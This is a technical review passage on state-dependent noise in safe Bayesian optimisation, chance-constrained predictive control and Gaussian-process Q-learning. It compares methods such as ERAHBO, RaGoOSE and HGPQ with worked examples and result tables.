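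In a safe search, the noise penalty can also slow expansion. RaGoOSE partly avoids this by applying the penalty to the target and not to the expanders, so it can cross a noisy region to reach a quiet target. But the optimistic safe set includes only points that the current expanders could help certify as safe. If a wide noisy region surrounds the safe set, every target available outside the safe set is noisy, and the search may stay inside without learning that there are better, quieter settings beyond the noisy region.

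Suppose α is 1 and the lower bound on the noise variance is 0.45 higher in the noisy region than inside the safe set. A target in the noisy region then needs an optimistic average cost at least 0.45 lower than the best inside the safe set. Starting with a small α and raising it later would make expansion easier. Because the GPs for cost and noise are separate, an engineer can re-rank the settings already tried for any α without further runs, but this cannot recover settings the search never reached.

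### Fewer repeats and noisier constraints

Che and colleagues' method, ERAHBO, follows RAHBO but uses fewer repeat runs. It runs each setting between 2 and 20 times. After each run, it compares the setting's optimistic mean-variance score with the best pessimistic score among the settings already tried. It stops repeating the setting if, even on the optimistic estimate, that setting is unlikely to be the best.

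They tested it on choosing settings for reinforcement learning algorithms, where training the same algorithm twice can give very different results. The tests used recorded outcomes for 19 combinations of algorithm and task, with 512 configurations of each and 50 training runs per configuration. The last column of the table gives the number of training runs needed to reduce the regret to a quarter of its initial value, averaged over the 11 combinations where every method reached that level.

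| | Average rank (1 is best) | Training runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| ERAHBO, 2 to 20 runs | 1.79 | 194 |
| RAHBO, 2 runs | 2.37 | 148 |
| RAHBO, 20 runs | 2.42 | 305 |
| GP-UCB, 20 runs | 3.42 | 359 |

RAHBO with two runs per configuration improved quickly at first but ended with worse configurations than ERAHBO. ERAHBO did poorly on tasks where good configurations were rare, because without a strong result to compare against, it could not reject poor configurations early and used its budget on repeat runs. A safe search that starts from a poor controller could have the same problem in its first rounds.

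The regret theorem for ERAHBO allows the number of repeats to change between rounds, but Che and colleagues say it does not fully cover a rule that uses the readings to decide when to stop repeating. Their method also has no safety constraint. In a safe search, stopping early would save time and expose the machine to fewer runs at bad settings, but it would leave fewer readings of the constraint.

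By contrast, Tokmak and colleagues' sampling method allows the noise in the constraint to vary but does not penalise noise in the reward.

König and colleagues name varying noise in the constraint as future work for RaGoOSE. Modelling this noise would not require extra runs on the axis, since each batch of ten already gives ten vibration readings. A fourth GP could model the variance of these readings, and its upper bound could replace the constant noise level in the constraint model, as RAHBO already does for the cost. The safe set would then grow more slowly where vibration readings are noisy, and a dangerous setting there would be less likely to be classed as safe because of a reading that was low by chance.

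## Controlling systems whose noise depends on the state

When an engineer tunes a controller, each trial ends with a score and the next one starts afresh. In a running machine, a disturbance also changes the states that follow. Because the noise depends on the state, the amount that builds up depends on which states the machine passes through, and a controller can reduce it by choosing a different path.

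In simplified form, Menner and Berntorp describe such a system as

xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, uₜ) + f(xₜ) + εₜ,

where xₜ is the state at time step t, uₜ is the control input, such as a force, and g is the part of the physics that the engineer already knows. A GP learns the unknown part f from the differences between the observed states and the predictions of g. The noise εₜ has variance r(xₜ).

### Chance constraints and safety margins

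Gaussian noise is unbounded, so under any controller a single disturbance could push the state past a safety limit. A chance constraint therefore requires the state to stay within its limits with a chosen probability at each time step. This applies outcome safety to every step of a trajectory.

A predictive controller uses the model to plan several steps ahead, applies only the first input of the plan, measures the new state and plans again. To satisfy a chance constraint, it keeps the planned average away from the limit by a multiple of the predicted standard deviation. Control engineers call this tightening the constraint.

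Menner and Berntorp's example is a simulated object that moves along a line against unknown friction, with a speed limit of 1 m/s in either direction. At velocity v, the GP predicts the friction with mean μ(v), posterior variance σ²(v) and noise variance r(v). After a time step of length T, the velocity then has a predicted mean of v + T(u − μ(v)) and a predicted variance of T²(σ²(v) + r(v)). With a margin of two standard deviations, the plan has to satisfy

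v + T(u − μ(v)) + 2T √(σ²(v) + r(v)) ≤ 1,

and a matching condition for the limit at −1.

In the simulation, r(v) is 0.2 for all backward velocities and rises to 1.0 at 1 m/s forwards. Suppose a time step lasts 0.1 seconds and the GP's estimate of the average friction is already precise enough that σ² is negligible. At 0.8 m/s forwards, r is 0.84 and the margin is 0.18 m/s, so the controller can plan an average next speed of at most 0.82 m/s. At the same speed backwards, r is 0.2 and the margin is only 0.09 m/s, so the controller can plan for up to 0.91 m/s.

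Predictions further ahead also have to include the noise from earlier steps. If one time step multiplies an existing deviation by a factor a, the variance S of the predicted velocity follows

Sₜ₊₁ = a²Sₜ + T²(σ²(vₜ) + r(vₜ)).

With constant noise, the standard deviation after ten steps is 1.7 times the one-step value if a is 0.8, 3.2 times if a is 1, and 9.2 times if a is 1.2. It levels off in a system that damps disturbances but grows quickly in an unstable one. A path through states with little noise adds less variance, so the system can later operate closer to its limits.

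The GP's error in μ(v) hardly changes while the object stays near one velocity, as with repeated runs at one setting, but the formula treats it as independent from step to step, like the noise. With a = 1, these errors add up over ten steps to about ten times the error from one step, while the standard deviation of independent noise grows only 3.2-fold. A controller that adds up posterior variances as if the errors were independent can therefore make its margins too small.

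### A speed limit with uncertain friction

In Menner and Berntorp's simulation, the object had to move 1 m ahead and, after two seconds, return to the start. The controller minimised the sum of ten times the squared distance from the target and the squared input. The speed limit was a chance constraint that had to hold with a probability of 95.44%, the probability that a Gaussian variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean.

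The researchers ran 500 trials, each time training three GPs on 100 friction readings at random velocities between −1 and 1 m/s. One GP estimated state-dependent noise with the alternating method described earlier. The second used a constant noise variance of 0.2, the lowest in the data, and the third used 1, the highest within the speed limits.

| Noise model | Lowest cost | Median cost | Highest cost | Speed limit violations |
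|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, state-dependent | 82.2 | 86.8 | 92.1 | 2% |
| Low constant (0.2) | 77.1 | 81.3 | 86.6 | 22% |
| High constant (1) | 89.0 | 94.1 | 100.2 | 1% |

The violation rates cover only the first and third seconds, when the object was setting off towards a new target.

With the learned noise, the controller was cautious when moving forwards and used more of the permitted speed when moving backwards. Its median cost was 8% lower than with the high constant, and its highest cost in any trial was below the high constant's median. The violation rate of 2% is close to the 2.3% expected from the margin, because only one side of the distribution matters near a limit.

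The low constant reduced the cost further by breaking the limit. At 1 m/s forwards, its margin is only 0.9 standard deviations of the true noise, so the risk of breaking the limit is 19% per step.

Menner and Berntorp chose both constants by hand, as the two extremes. A fitted constant would have been a stronger baseline. The true noise variance averages 0.4 over the training velocities, so a fit would probably give a value near that. The one-step risk at the limit would then be about 10% forwards and 0.2% backwards. The average would be about 5%, far below the 22% in the table, but the risk in the noisy direction would still be too high.

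The task was also easier than safe exploration because the 100 readings covered the whole permitted range before the controller started, including the noisy velocities near the forward limit. On a real machine, someone would first have to collect those readings without a noise model to set the margins.

### When only the model is uncertain

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, also describe a predictive controller for "state-dependent uncertainty", but they mean the GP's posterior variance. Their system is deterministic, so the same input in the same state always leads to the same next state, and all uncertainty about future states comes from not knowing the dynamics f. The measurements are noisy, but the GP treats the noise variance as constant.

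This lets them set a stricter requirement than a chance constraint, which is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits at every time step, however long it runs. Noise with Gaussian tails would make this very hard to guarantee, because even a 0.1% risk per step gives a 63% chance of a violation over a thousand steps. Koller and colleagues say they assume a deterministic system because it is difficult to design a suitable backup controller for a random one.

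Instead of a predicted variance, their controller calculates a region that must contain the next state if the GP's confidence bounds hold. With a single state variable, suppose the true state lies within a distance l of the planned one. The next state then lies within

|a|·l + βσ + L·l + ½M·l²

of its planned value, where a is the slope of the known model g, L is the steepest slope of the unknown part f, and M limits how fast the slope of g changes. The term βσ is the confidence bound at the planned state. With several state variables, the regions are ellipsoids.

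These regions grow quickly. If a is 1, L is 0.2, M is zero and βσ is 0.1 at each step, the distance is 0.1 after one step, 0.22 after two and 0.74 after five. Koller and colleagues also derive a version that uses the slope of the GP's predicted mean, which can give smaller regions.

The user must supply a backup controller and a region of states where that controller is known to be safe. Before applying an input, the predictive controller must find a plan that begins with this input and returns the system to the safe region, with every ellipsoid along the way inside the limits. It also plans a second trajectory, with the same first input, to perform the task well. This trajectory can use less cautious predictions because the controller relies on the return plan for safety.

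This controller can pass closer to a limit after collecting data near it. The margins in Menner and Berntorp's simulation come mostly from noise, so more data would hardly reduce them.

### Tuning a predictive controller

Predictive controllers have settings that can change how noisy the results are. Guzman, Oliveira and Ramos (2020), in *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, studied model predictive path integral control (MPPI). MPPI adds random changes to a planned sequence of inputs, simulates each version in a model, and averages the changes, giving more weight to versions that do better on the control objective.

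A setting called the temperature, λ, determines how strongly the cost affects the weights, which are roughly proportional to exp(−cost/λ). For two simulated versions with costs of 10 and 12, the one with the lower cost gets 88% of the weight if λ is 1 but only 55% if λ is 10. The other tuned setting is the size of the random changes.

On the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the controller has to swing up, the scatter of the total reward increased with λ. The scatter was much smaller near the best settings than elsewhere. As on the positioning axis, searching for the best average would therefore lead to consistent results, even without a noise penalty.

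Guzman and colleagues use a formula for the noise instead of a second GP:

√r(x) = z · exp(wᵀφ(x)) + ζ,

where x contains the controller's settings, φ(x) is a list of simple functions of them, such as powers, w contains the weights to be learned, z sets the overall scale and ζ is a minimum noise level. If φ(x) contains only a few functions, this model has far less freedom than a second GP, which helps when there are few trials. However, the user has to choose functions that can represent the true noise.

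The user can fit the noise formula together with the GP's other parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. Alternatively, the user can first fit a curve to the average reward at randomly chosen settings, then fit the noise formula to the absolute residuals. For Gaussian noise, the average absolute residual is 0.80 √r(x), so without a correction the second approach would underestimate the noise variance by about 36%.

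Guzman and colleagues report that experiments on simulated control tasks and a physical robot favour this approach over methods that assume constant noise. The search maximises the average reward and has no safety constraint. A follow-up, *Bayesian Optimisation for Robust Model Predictive Control under Model Parameter Uncertainty* (2022), also tunes the probability distributions of the parameters in the controller's model of the system.

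### Learning the value of each input

The controllers above need a model of how the system moves, and small errors in that model can build up over many steps. Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning (HGPQ), a reinforcement learning method by Bloor and colleagues, instead learns how good each input is. They designed it for automated laboratories, where each episode is a complete experiment and only tens to hundreds can be run.

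The Q-function Qₜ(x, u) is the average total reward from time step t onwards if the controller applies input u in state x and the best possible inputs afterwards. Given this function, the controller only has to pick the input with the highest value.

HGPQ uses one GP for each time step and works backwards from the end of the episode. For each recorded transition from state x to next state x′ with reward ρ, it calculates a Bellman target,

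y = ρ + the highest value of μₜ₊₁(x′, u) over all inputs u,

where μₜ₊₁ is the predicted mean of the next time step's GP. If the reward is 0.2 and the best predicted value from the next state is 0.5, the target is 0.7. At the last step, the target is just the reward. In many chemical processes the reward arrives only when the batch is finished, so the targets for earlier steps consist almost entirely of predictions.

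### Why the learning rate is a Kalman gain

Ordinary Q-learning moves its current estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new target. This learning rate usually needs tuning. If α is too high, the estimate follows the noise, and if α is too low, learning takes too many episodes.

Bloor and colleagues treat the target as a noisy measurement of the Q-function. Suppose the current estimate has variance σ² and the target has an independent error with variance r. After the update, the average squared error is

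(1 − α)²σ² + α²r.

The first term is the part of the old error that remains, and the second is the noise that the update lets in. The sum is smallest when

α = σ²/(σ² + r).

This is the Kalman gain, which engineers use to combine predictions with sensor readings. When σ² = 1, it equals 1/(1 + r), the factor by which a GP multiplies a single reading. If the same state and input recur, the rate for the n-th target is 1/(n + r/σ²), where σ² is the variance before the first target. For σ² = 1 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.67, 0.40 and 0.29 for the first three targets. The rate falls as the estimate improves, so the user does not need to set a schedule.

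For a different state-input pair, the gain has the same denominator, but the numerator is the posterior covariance between that pair and the measured one, so each target also updates the estimates nearby. Applying the updates for all the targets, in any order, gives exactly the heteroscedastic GP posterior with the matrix Rₙ. The user then has to estimate the noise variance of each target instead of choosing a learning rate.

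### A noise variance for each target

A target's error has three sources: randomness in the reward, randomness in the next state, and the next time step's GP being wrong about the value of that state. The randomness in the reward and next state is independent across transitions, but transitions that lead to similar states share the GP's error.

HGPQ leaves this shared error out of the noise variance. Suppose the next GP overestimates the value of some region by 0.3, and 100 transitions lead there. All 100 targets are then 0.3 too high, and so is their average. Adding 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance of each target would treat the errors as independent, as if averaging could reduce the error to about 0.03. It would also give every target less weight and slow down learning. In HGPQ, the error stays in the targets as a bias, which should shrink as the next GP improves.

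The noise estimate excludes most of this error because it uses leave-one-out residuals, with the logarithmic correction described earlier. Each residual compares a target with a prediction from its neighbours, so any error the target shares with them cancels. This leaves mostly independent noise, along with errors around steep changes in value.

The posterior variance of the Q-function therefore also excludes the shared error. Confidence bounds based on this variance could be too narrow, especially in early episodes. HGPQ uses the posterior to choose informative inputs rather than to certify safe ones.

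The complete method works as follows.

1. Run between 5 and 20 initial episodes with inputs spread evenly over the permitted range.
2. At the last time step, calculate the targets, estimate their noise variances and fit the GP.
3. Use this GP to calculate the targets for the previous time step, and continue back to the first.
4. Run a new episode. At each step, draw a random function from the posterior and apply the input that maximises it. With a probability of 10%, apply a completely random input instead.
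5. Add the new transitions to the data and refit all the GPs, beginning again at the last time step.

When the budget runs out, the final controller always picks the input with the highest predicted mean.

### Results on five simulated tasks

Bloor and colleagues tested HGPQ on a linear system whose reward keeps changing sign, a chemical reactor, a culture of photosynthetic bacteria, a pendulum, and a spring-mounted mass that has to reach a target. They measured how many of 15 performance levels each run reached, with levels based on the gap to the best return any method found.

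Across all five tasks, HGPQ reached 69% of the levels within 150 episodes and 77% within 300. Earlier GP methods with a preset or tuned learning rate reached about half within 300. Only Ensemble-DQN, a deep learning method that trains five neural networks, reached as many levels as HGPQ, but it needed 2,000 episodes.

HGPQ learned fastest on the pendulum and the spring, but several methods did about as well on the linear system. With 2,000 episodes, three methods overtook it on the reactor and one on the bacteria. These comparisons show that HGPQ learns quickly, but the methods differ in much more than their noise models.

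A better test of the noise model changes only the variances in HGPQ. The table gives the average return after 150 episodes with 95% intervals, and higher is better. The tuned constant is a small minimum variance plus a fixed fraction of the GP's prior variance, with the fraction chosen separately for each task.

| Task | Variance for each target | Tuned constant | Minimum variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
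| Reactor | 0.048 ± 0.014 | 0.020 ± 0.019 | 0.004 ± 0.022 |
| Bacteria | 0.137 ± 0.017 | 0.081 ± 0.038 | −0.356 ± 0.097 |
| Pendulum | −0.26 ± 0.03 | −1.11 ± 0.68 | −1.81 ± 0.40 |
| Spring | −0.097 ± 0.013 | −0.224 ± 0.049 | −0.271 ± 0.031 |

The reactor and the bacterial culture are the most relevant tasks here because their noise depends on the state. Random changes in the reaction rates have little effect while the reactor is cold and a large effect near its temperature limit. In the culture, the noise grows with the amount of biomass. On the reactor, the intervals for HGPQ and the tuned constant still overlap after 150 episodes, but after 300 the return is clearly higher for HGPQ (0.059) than for the tuned constant (0.007).

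Bloor and colleagues also estimated a single noise level for each time step in several ways. Putting a log-normal prior on that level worked better than the tuned constant. The return after 150 episodes was 4% lower than HGPQ's on the reactor (±29 percentage points) and 11% lower on the bacteria (±6), compared with gaps of 58% and 41% for the tuned constant. Much of HGPQ's advantage in the table therefore seems to come from estimating the noise level well, and a smaller part from letting it vary between targets.

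A test on the pendulum and the spring supports the same conclusion. Randomly shuffling HGPQ's variances among the targets raised the final cost 6.5-fold on the pendulum and 3.2-fold on the spring. Giving all the targets of a time step the same typical variance did less harm, and the effect on the pendulum was not statistically significant. Assigning a high variance to the wrong target can therefore be worse than not distinguishing between targets.

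The results on shared error are mixed. Adding the next GP's posterior variance to each target slowed early learning on the pendulum and the spring, as expected, but it also lowered the final cost on the spring from 0.097 to 0.069. A version that described the shared errors more completely, by modelling their correlations, and used a single noise level had a return 105% lower than HGPQ's on the reactor and 74% lower on the bacteria.

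### Penalties, random inputs and the convergence proof

HGPQ penalizes violations of the safety limits but does not prevent them. On the reactor, the return is the amount of product as a fraction of the largest attainable amount, minus a penalty for exceeding 420 K or 800 litres. Exceeding the temperature limit by 8 K for one time step reduces the return as much as losing 1% of the maximum product. The controller can therefore learn to avoid large violations, but only after some have occurred, and it may still allow small ones that increase the yield.

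The initial episodes and the random inputs add to the risk, because HGPQ chooses them without regard to the limits. Leaving out the random inputs after the initial episodes did not significantly reduce the final return on any task. An engineer could therefore omit them, but the proof that HGPQ converges relies on them to keep the system visiting the whole region of interest.

Besides excluding re-estimated noise variances, that proof assumes a fixed kernel, while HGPQ refits the kernel after every episode. With the kernel used for the nonlinear tasks, the error bound approaches zero only if the states and inputs together have at most three dimensions, and the reactor has seven. Even with three, the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/80), where n is the number of episodes, so halving it would take about 2⁸⁰ times as many episodes. Increasing all the noise variances on a fixed schedule would make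 the bound converge in any number of dimensions, but HGPQ does not do this.

Each episode is one batch of bacteria and represents 240 hours, so running 300 batches in sequence in a real laboratory would take more than eight years. The results after 150 or fewer episodes are therefore more relevant to slow experiments than the final results.

Bloor and colleagues plan to handle the constraints directly in future work. The variances that HGPQ learns could not serve as safety margins, because they describe noise in the predicted value, not in the temperature. A chance constraint would need a separate model of how much the temperature can vary near the reactor's limit, where the reaction rates cause the most noise.
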